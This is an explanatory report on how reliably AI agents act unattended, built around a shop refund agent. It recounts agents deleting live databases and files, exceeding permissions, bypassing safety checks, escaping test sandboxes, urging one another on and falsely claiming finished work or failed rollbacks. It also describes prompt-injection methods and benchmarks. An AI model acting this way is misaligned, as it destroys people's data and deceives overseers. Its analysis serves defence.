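A customer-service agent meets the same kind of request many times, so one success is weak evidence. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success, which is useful when somebody will pick the best attempt and misleading when nobody will.)

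To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for a task is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, or C(c, k) / C(n, k). The benchmark then averages these estimates over its tasks. If the refund agent correctly handles a request about a broken kettle in six of eight attempts, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, and its estimated pass^2 for that task is 54%.

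An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task will succeed in all eight of eight attempts at a task only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). GPT-4o's pass^8, the rate at which it succeeds in all eight attempts, was below 25% on the τ-bench shop tasks.

The 43% is based on the assumption that attempts are independent and every task is equally hard. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes pass^k higher than this calculation gives. In Sierra's bank, GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of tasks on one attempt. If that had been its chance on every task, it would have passed about 0.4% of them four times in a row, but the actual figure was 9.3%. For GPT-5.5, which passed 37.4% on one attempt, the calculation gives 2% and the actual figure was 20.6%. Evidently both models could do some tasks fairly dependably and others hardly at all.

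The difference between average success and pass^8 matters when no one checks an agent's calls. Suppose one agent always fails the same tenth of tasks, and another fails any task one time in ten. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 90% for the first and 43% for the second. A shop could find out which requests the first agent fails and send those to a clerk, but it couldn't tell which of the second agent's refunds to check.

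Zapier reports that its total scores typically vary by less than 1% between runs, but the total could stay the same even if different tasks failed each time.

### Many calls in one run

Errors also accumulate within a run. If every call has the same chance p of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all n calls are right is pⁿ:

| Accuracy per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 100 calls |
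|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A refund agent that gets each call right 99% of the time will get through 20 calls without an error about 82% of the time, and through 100 calls about 37% of the time. Long runs are common in office work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) gives an average of 49 tool calls per task for GPT-5.5. At 99% accuracy, all 49 would be right in about 61% of runs.

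These figures are too pessimistic for an agent that notices its errors. If it corrects half of them before they do damage, its effective accuracy is 99.5%, and the chance of a good outcome rises to 90% for 20 calls and 61% for 100. But this only works for calls the agent can correct, such as lookups, not for refunds or emails.

Errors are often related. Suppose an agent makes 20 wrong calls across 100 runs of 20 calls each. If the errors were spread at random, they would spoil about 18 runs. If they all came from a single misunderstanding of the refund policy, they might fall in one run, leaving the other 99 clean. The share of clean runs would be higher, but the agent could issue 20 wrongful refunds in a row in the one bad run.

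Accuracy can also decline as a run gets longer. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of web agents that completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but under 10% of the same tasks when they came after a long history. If the refund agent's accuracy fell from 99% to 98% after the first 20 calls, its chance of making 100 correct calls would be 16% instead of 37%. A shop that plans to run the agent all day should test it on full days, because the decline would not show up in short conversations.

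### Valid calls with the wrong effect

Most of these benchmarks assume that the tools work. Real services time out, and a timeout can leave the agent unable to tell whether its call took effect. Suppose the agent asks the payment company to send the £40 and gets no reply. The customer may get £80 if the money was sent and the agent tries again, or nothing if the money wasn't sent and the agent gives up.

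Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, defines this kind of ambiguity as a case where two histories look the same to the agent and no next step is safe in both. A better model can make a better guess, but it cannot be sure of the right answer without the missing information. In the running example, look_up_order does not show past refunds, so the agent has no way to find out whether a refund was already issued.

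The shop can fix the tool by letting the agent check whether the refund went through, or by attaching a unique reference to each refund so that the payment company ignores a second request with the same reference. The second fix makes refund requests idempotent, which means that repeating one has no further effect.

Wang measured how much redesigning a tool's interface helps. Each comparison varied only the interface and kept the task, starting data, injected fault and model the same. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. When replies went missing after an action had taken effect, interfaces designed for this situation reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 76.4). When data had gone out of date or the agent had lost its permission partway through, a similar redesign reduced unsafe changes by 50 percentage points. Wang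 counted a run as correct if the agent properly refused or stopped, a rule that also makes sense for refunds.

The tests introduced the faults deliberately, so these numbers don't measure how often a real payment service loses a reply. The tests also ran in small artificial environments. They are still good evidence that a capable model can issue duplicate refunds through valid calls, and that a shop should check its tools before paying for a better model.

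A call can also fail without an error message. Wang tested this by having tools report success when nothing had changed, or failure when the change had already happened. Giving agents a way to verify the result cut incorrect final claims by 27.8 points, though the benefit varied a lot between models.

Agents also report success falsely when their tools are working. Zapier cites an analysis of failed AutomationBench tasks in which Anthropic's Opus declared the job done in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. One common pattern was to process part of a list and then write a summary as if the whole list were finished. Newer models may do better, but AutomationBench's scoring ignores the agent's reply, so a higher score would not show it. A clerk who reviews only the agent's summaries each evening would miss most of these failures and would need the payment company's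 records to catch them.

### Judging the steps in between

An agent can reach the right final state through a faulty sequence of calls. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' calls in order and marked the first one that could not run, for instance because a record it needed did not exist yet or an argument was malformed. They tested three models and four ways of organising the agent on 564 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, τ³-bench and ToolSandbox, for a total of 6,768 runs.

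The most extreme case was an older open-weight model, Llama-4 Maverick, which had to follow an unchecked plan. It completed 148 of 200 Berkeley tasks, but in 138 of those runs it made at least one invalid call and recovered. GPT-5.4 with an unchecked plan completed 94% of the same tasks and made no invalid calls in 47% of its runs. When another step checked the plan before anything ran, the share of runs without invalid calls rose to 94% and the success rate stayed the same.

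Checking the plan did not consistently help on τ³-bench's airline and shop tasks. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the plans go out of date as the simulated customer responds, which would also happen with real customers.

Frequent invalid calls in a test are a reason to look closely at the valid ones, even if the agent recovers. A rejected call usually changes nothing, but it can show that the agent is guessing. For example, a shop's agent might guess an order number, and the host might reject it because no such order exists. That guess was harmless only by luck, since another number might have belonged to a real customer.

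A run with no invalid calls can still refund the wrong customer, and only a check of the final state would catch that. If the agent skips an identity check but happens to refund the right person, it would pass both the test for invalid calls and the check of the final state. To catch the skipped step, the shop needs an explicit rule that the identity check comes before the refund, and a program that checks the log for that order.

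Reading or disclosing too much data may not show up in the final state either. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents for data leakage on 12 realistic tasks, including customer support, with nobody trying to trick them. They used language models as judges, with a separate rubric for each task, and found that no agent was both fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate a leakage rate, but the result gives the shop a reason to test what its agent puts in emails as well as what it does to the database.

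### What a test report needs to contain

A public leaderboard can help the shop choose a model. To support leaving the agent unattended, a test report has to cover the shop's own agent and should include:

- The exact model, prompt, tools, permissions and host settings, including any second model that steps in. On Zapier's leaderboard, one Claude Fable 5.1 entry relied on Opus 5 for about 40% of the tasks.
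- Whether anyone, real or simulated, could approve calls or answer questions during the test. A score earned with a helpful clerk does not carry over to a night shift without one.
- Tasks drawn from the shop's real requests, including some where the agent should refuse, ask a question or do nothing.
- Wrong irreversible calls, counted separately from unfinished tasks. An average that mixes a missing email with a wrongful refund is of little use.
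- Results for repeated attempts at each task, and for runs as long as the agent will have in practice.
- Results when replies go missing, data is out of date or a tool reports the wrong outcome.
- A comparison of the agent's final claims with the actual records, and a check of the log for skipped steps, unrequested actions and disclosures.

It also needs tests with planted instructions and with harmful requests, which later sections cover.

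An evaluation report should state the number of trials, because an agent that makes no errors in a small test may still have a substantial error rate. If an agent makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). An agent that passed all 114 shop tasks in τ³-bench in a single run could therefore fail about 2.6% of similar requests. A shop would need about 3,000 trials without a wrongful refund to be reasonably confident that such refunds occur in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and the simulated customers would have to resemble its real ones.

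## Accidents when no one checked the call

Tests with simulated customers can miss hazards that exist only in a real company, such as a powerful credential left in an old file. In April 2026 a coding agent found such a credential at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, and used it to delete the company's live database. The founder and the infrastructure provider both published accounts of the accident, so outsiders can follow it almost call by call.

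### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS was using Cursor, a popular coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described these steps the next day:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
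2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
3. It went looking for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API a single request, which contained the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume. The ID belonged to the production volume, which held the live data.
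5. The token's scope turned out to include deleting volumes, so the API carried out the request at once. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, and they disappeared with it.

Crane says it took nine seconds, too short for anyone watching to interrupt. The newest backup PocketOS could still reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

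The agent put the API request inside a shell command, as it had no "delete volume" tool. A host that lets an agent run any command has in effect approved the use of every API that any key on the machine can access. Crane had written safety rules into the project's instructions but does not say which approval settings Cursor was using, so it is unclear whether anyone had a chance to refuse the command.

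### What the agent was asked to do, and what came back

Accounts of the agent's task differ. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post contains no such command, and Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the agent deleted the volume without being told to. These two accounts are the closest to first-hand evidence, but they may not be fully independent, since Railway may have learned about the task from Crane. The difference matters because it determines whether the agent misread a vague request or acted on its own initiative. Neither Crane nor Railway gives the exact wording of the task.

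Reports also differ on the recovery. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. That matches Crane's first post, written when Railway still had no answer after more than 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April update, which said Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". The later statements should settle the matter, although the claim that all the data was recovered comes from Railway.

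Abdelwahab also disputes that the backups were gone. Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. PocketOS could not have known this on the Saturday, and for about three days the deletion appeared irreversible to the company. Only Railway could undo it.

### The case against Railway and the case against the founder

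Crane blames Railway more than the agent. The API deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation, the backups were stored on the volume they were meant to protect, and the domain token could do anything its owner could. Crane adds that the day before the accident, Railway was promoting a coding-agent MCP server built on the same permission system. Crane also partly blames Cursor, whose advertised guardrails against destructive actions did not stop the deletion.

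Critics answered that Crane had left a powerful key where an agent could find it. One user in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, wrote that others would be fine as long as they didn't keep a production key in a random file. A commenter on Hacker News found the complaint about confirmation odd, since an API has nowhere to type "DELETE".

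Crane overstated the problem with Railway's permissions by claiming that its tokens cannot be limited by environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, a single project, or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice of scope obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. A user in the same forum thread also asked for scoped keys, so Crane was probably not the only customer who had missed them.

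The objection to typing "DELETE" is correct, since an agent that can write the request can also write the confirmation. But Crane had anticipated this and asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. After the accident, Railway instead made its API delay every volume deletion by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. That change supports Crane's main complaint, because Railway had given people using the dashboard a protection that it withheld from programs.

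### Replit, and deletions later in 2026

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a service that writes and hosts apps, wiped a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin. He had told the agent to freeze all changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

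Replit's agent already had access to the live data as part of its normal work, so it did not have to search for a key. In both accidents, a written prohibition failed to stop the agent. Lemkin's freeze and Crane's project rules were both text in the model's input, and neither removed the agent's ability to delete data.

In July 2026 several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, investigated a handful of these reports, and Willison (2026) reproduced his explanation. In most cases, the agent tried to set up a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of a user's personal files, then deleted `$HOME` by mistake, with the real files in it. The users had given Codex full access, without its sandbox (a restricted area that limits what commands can access) or auto review, in which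 a model checks risky actions.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that an agent reviewing another agent's work got the path wrong and deleted most of the investor Matt Shumer's home directory. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the model correctly finished a task for the developer Joey Kudish and then started a cleanup he had never requested, though he had backups.

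OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a related case, summarised by the system that monitors the company's internal agents. A user had authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the summary. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it cleaned up machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, which the user's permission did not cover. It killed active processes and removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

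Some destructive calls look harmless. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it wipes before use, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. This affected all 22 tables. The only source is a single Reddit post, so this is weaker evidence than the OpenAI cases, but the mechanism is plausible, and a person approving commands by name could easily have approved this one.

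### Vague requests and helpful agents

In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, kept on both the programmer's computer and a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their computer.

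Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been a colleague's. The refund agent could make the same error if a customer named Jane Smith asked it to cancel "my order" and the shop had several customers with that name.

The log also includes the agent that searched for other credentials after a login error, much as the one at PocketOS did. In another case, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing new software, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check. An error message or a failed check is often the only thing protecting the shared system, and an agent trained to complete tasks can easily treat it as an obstacle to get around. If the payment company rejected a refund as too large, such an agent might split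 it into two smaller ones.

Besides deleting data, an unchecked agent can publish files or use credentials without permission. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that had to list large lakes and cite a web page as its source. It worked out the right answer with its own program, so it had no page to cite. It uploaded its file to the internet without asking the user, and cited that. The list of lakes was harmless, but uploading a shop's customer list in the same way would be a data breach. In another of these cases, a model answering a question about earnings in a Californian county used an exposed API key without authorisation. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up.

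### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the agents to break into simulated targets and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The results are therefore of little use for estimating how often an ordinary agent would attack anything, but more useful as evidence of how an agent behaves when the limits of its task are missing or wrong.

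In the most serious case, test agents at OpenAI got around their isolation and entered parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of the model hub Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Much of the activity came from agents stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. One agent noted that the user had not asked for work on the real Hugging Face and paused, but another agent told it to go ahead. That exchange is a reason not to count one agent's permission to another as a check when designing approvals.

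In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents were sending each other unauthorised messages and accessing the internet without permission. The people who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this activity was, and the main intrusion followed within days. OpenAI was checking the agents' actions after execution, but the findings did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

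Other cases started with a faulty test environment. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that runs tests for AI developers, had told models they had no internet access when they did. One target's made-up name happened to match that of a real website, and the model attacked it. The AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but had not specified what else they could use it for. The institute counted 19 events outside the intended limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest a model from another lab. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in those tests.

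Anthropic's models also reached real companies from Irregular's environment. In its September assessment, Anthropic only partly blamed the misconfiguration. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but they saw evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and recklessly carried on with the task. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned, though it found no attempt to conceal anything. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's earlier caution that the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison.

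A shop could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose a developer tells the refund agent that it is in a test with no real payments, but leaves the live payment key in place. Real order numbers and replies from the payment company would be evidence against the developer's statement. Anthropic's finding suggests the agent might keep issuing refunds anyway.

### Four causes and the checks that were missing

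These accidents have four main causes. As in the first section, the agent may make a mistake, here about what the call will affect, or take initiative beyond the request. The system around the agent may also give it permission to do more than the task needs, or let the call take effect without a person's confirmation. Most of the accidents needed at least one cause from the agent and one from the system around it.

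| Case | Why the agent made the call | What let it through | Check that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Initiative, perhaps with a wrong belief that the volume belonged to staging | Excess permission and missing confirmation | A token limited to web domains |
| Replit | Initiative, against an explicit freeze | Excess permission and missing confirmation | No access to the live database during development |
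| GPT-5.6 home folders | Wrong belief about which folder it was deleting, sometimes after an unrequested cleanup | Excess permission | The sandbox that users had left off |
| Three virtual machines | Initiative in replacing the named machines | Missing confirmation | Code that accepts only the machines the user named |
| Opus 5 and the scratch database | Wrong belief about what the command would wipe | Excess permission and missing confirmation | Read-only access to the live database |
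| Remote branches | Initiative, based on a vague request | Missing confirmation | Showing the user the list of branches first |
| Job with a similar name | Wrong belief about which job the user meant | Missing confirmation | Asking the user to confirm the job and its owner |
| Search for other credentials | Initiative after an error | Excess permission | Keeping credentials for other tasks out of reach |
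| Uploaded lake data | Initiative to satisfy a citation rule | Missing confirmation | Approval before any upload |
| Tests at Irregular | Wrong belief that real systems were simulated | Excess permission, through an internet connection left open by mistake | A verified block on internet access |
| AI Security Institute tests | Initiative beyond the intended limits | Excess permission, through open internet access | A list of permitted sites, enforced outside the model |
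| OpenAI's test agents | Initiative on tasks they could not solve | Weak isolation | Stopping the tests after the first breach in May |

A more capable model might make fewer of the errors in the second column. The operator and its suppliers can change what is in the third column without waiting for a better model. Narrow credentials and working backups, which a later section covers, also don't depend on anyone paying attention.

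Cyera, a security company, studied 344 incidents at companies and estimated that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of them, according to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. That estimate holds only if the person notices what is wrong. At PocketOS, the request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show that it was the production volume. Crane would probably have refused the deletion anyway, since the task didn't call for deleting anything. But someone who had asked the agent to delete a staging volume might well have approved it. For the same reason, a clerk reviewing a refund for order A-1042 also needs to see the customer's name and what the customer wrote.

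### Why a confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as the agent's testimony, and many headline writers did too. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot.

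The caution is justified because a model answers a question about its past actions by generating new text from the conversation so far, which here included the rules, the deletion and an upset user. It has no separate record of why it chose the call. Another model that had never touched the database could probably have produced much the same confession from the same conversation.

In the PocketOS confession, the agent also said it had broken a rule that, as quoted, did not cover the deletion. The rule prohibited destructive commands in git, a system for managing versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The confession looks more like a model agreeing with an accusation than an accurate diagnosis. A company that relied on it could wrongly conclude that it already had the right rule and only needed a more obedient agent.

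Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. This claim was easier to check, but Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed it. An agent's false statements could also mislead an automated check, so Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the classifier that checks calls in Claude Code. Otherwise, the agent could persuade the classifier that the user had approved a call when they had not.

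An agent's account can be useful for finding out what happened. When Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and lecture notes while updating page numbers, it left a note that identified the missing files and suggested restoring them from Dropbox. Baude recovered the files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He could check the note against the folder. Nobody can check a statement such as "I guessed" in the same way, although a log can show whether an agent looked up a storage volume before deleting it.

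Reasoning text that a model wrote before the call is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. OpenAI found that monitors given this text detected misbehaviour substantially better than monitors given only actions and final answers. The text is still incomplete evidence, because in some of OpenAI's tests the reasoning looked honest and the false claim appeared only in the final answer. The best way to find a cause is to run the same task many times in a safe copy of the system and change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the error message. If the agent stops deleting volumes when the message includes an instruction to ask for help, the original wording was probably part of the cause.

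### Why a list of incidents gives no accident rate

Calculating an accident rate requires the number of accidents and the number of calls or tasks in which one could have happened. Public collections have incomplete counts of accidents and usually no count of calls or tasks. Cyera's researchers started from 7,246 public reports dated between September 2023 and May 2026 and confirmed real damage in 137 of the company cases, including 65 in which data was deleted. Dividing 137 by 7,246 would give the share of reports that met Cyera's criteria, which doesn't estimate the chance that a refund agent will do damage.

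The count also depends on who publishes incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an independent evaluator of AI models, has 44 entries, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards. That share partly reflects how much Anthropic discloses, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models cause half of all incidents. METR includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, which would exclude an agent that confused two folders by mistake. It also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and listed only the most interesting ones. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

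In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents that it classed as critical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. OpenAI warned that its reports do not show how frequently its models misbehave, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. A count based on headlines would include at least one incident that an AI agent may not have caused. When the finished season of a Swedish television show disappeared from a server, newspaper sources blamed an agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor", as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports.

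Companies' reassurances, like alarming headlines, can omit the rates needed to judge risk. In Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux says that the file deletions happen "extremely rarely". That may be true across all Codex sessions, but a user with full access and no sandbox needs the rate for sessions with those settings, and OpenAI gave neither rate.

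Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. This rate applies only to models with reduced safeguards on hacking exercises, and the rate per real opportunity would be higher if most of those runs never gave the model one. To get a rate for its own agent, the shop would have to count every refund the agent issues and have a clerk check a random sample, including refunds that no customer has complained about, against the payment company's records.

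## Instructions planted in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection, somebody deliberately puts a request where an agent will read it, hoping that the agent will carry it out, whereas the accidents in the previous section were unintended. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming the problem after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens.

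The host labels each part of the model's input as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give these sources different weight. But this weighting is learned, and the right wording can override it. The software doesn't stop a sentence in a tool result from shaping the next call just as a sentence from the user would.

Agents need some of the instructions in tool results, so developers can't just train a model to ignore them all. An error message may include an instruction to resend a date in another format, and an order may include a note for the courier to leave parcels next door. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark called AgentDyn that includes helpful instructions from third parties, so that ignoring them all is not a solution. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user, and it can make mistakes.

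If a chatbot follows an instruction planted in the text it reads, the user gets a bad answer and can disbelieve it, but when an agent does so, the host carries out the resulting call, which is usually valid and so passes the host's checks.

### A planted request in a customer's message

Suppose the shop saves messages from its contact form, and look_up_order returns them along with the order. Someone other than the buyer sends a message about order A-1042. Most of it is an ordinary delivery question, but in one paragraph the sender imitates a staff notice and asks whoever handles the order to send the buyer's details to an outside address.

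The stranger's paragraph has no effect until the buyer reports that the kettle arrived broken. The agent then looks up the order, and the host adds the result, including that paragraph, to the conversation. If the model mistakes the paragraph for a shop rule, it writes two calls, one to refund £40 and one to email the buyer's name and address to the stranger. The host attaches the shop's credentials and runs both. The buyer has no reason to complain because the refund arrives.

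A clerk who saw the email before it went out would probably notice the strange recipient, and code that accepts only the address on the order would probably block the email. Someone reviewing the emails that evening would find the leak too late to stop it.

The attacker in this example never talks to the agent, which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats as the defining feature of indirect prompt injection. The attacker only needs to place text somewhere the agent will look. One planted text can also reach many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it. A customer who types a false staff notice into the chat is attacking the agent directly, which is closer to the harmful requests covered in a later section.

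### The first demonstrations and AgentDojo

In February 2023, when few models had tools, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Some of their tests used a simulated search assistant built on GPT-4. In one, a passage in the middle of a Wikipedia article led the assistant to run a search that returned a second set of instructions. In another, they wrote the instructions in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits that a person skimming the page would not recognise as an instruction. The model decoded the string and followed the instructions.

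Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, turned the idea into a reusable test with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains how it works. The agent operates in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. Each test case pairs a task from the user, such as summarising unread emails, with a planted one, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The planted text is embedded in realistic content, and a program checks the simulated system to see whether the agent sent the data or moved the money. AgentDojo also gives the agent the planted task as an ordinary request, so that an agent too weak to carry out the attack isn't mistaken for a safe one.

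The attacks in AgentDojo were fairly simple, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged, and they expected others to add stronger ones.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

A success rate for prompt injection means little without the number of attempts allowed. The security company Gray Swan reports the chance that at least one attack works within 1, 10 or 15 attempts at the same scenario. Its benchmark grew out of a public competition, which Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to get 13 models to take a harmful action and conceal it. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Participants could see the full conversation, which real attackers seldom can.

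The table shows later Gray Swan results for individual models. The July figures come from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the September figures from Anthropic's card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the December figures from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
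|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | – | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | – | – | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | – | – | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | – | – | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December | – | – | 94.3% |

Opus 5's rate more than doubled between July and September, probably because the September set had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. Figures from different months are therefore a poor basis for ranking models, and Gemini 4 Argon may be no worse than Fable 5.1. The gap between Gemini and Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia, is far too large for the change in the test set to explain. Another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie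 to Achieve Higher Scores*.

The best models have improved a great deal in a year. In November 2025, a single strong attack from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded 33.6% of the time, and with 100 attempts, 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time. So in some scenarios the attacks apparently kept failing however often they were repeated, while in others they succeeded quickly. A shop can't know which kind it has until someone tests its agent.

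Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 happened when the model operated a computer through its screen, where the attack success rate was 4.1% within 15 attempts. When the model only called tools, as the refund agent does, the rate was 0.0%. That is encouraging for the shop, but the test used a fixed list of known attacks, and Anthropic warns that such lists can give false confidence.

Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker, which Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts at each scenario, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40. A detector that scans tool results for planted instructions reduced this to 18. Without the detector, the attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only 7 scenarios, although Sonnet 5 had done worse than Opus 5 on the July list. A model's rank on a fixed list is evidently a poor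 predictor of how well it resists a trained attacker.

This test favours the attacker, since real attackers rarely know exactly how an agent is deployed, and 200 attempts might attract attention. It also shows that attackers improve. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test in February.

OpenAI trains its models on injections written by GPT-Red, its automated attacker. In the company's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, whereas the Gray Swan figure is 8.5%. Training against one attacker probably gives less protection against others.

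An attack's success also depends on where the text is planted. *LivePI* (2026) ran each of its attacks once and found that those in emails worked 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model, while those in group chats worked on every model tested. Larger models are not always more resistant. In *INFUSE* (2026), single attack runs succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, but the rate was 26.3% against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

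OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even at Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who planted the same text with 1,000 similar shops could expect it to work about once.

### The note-deleting experiment

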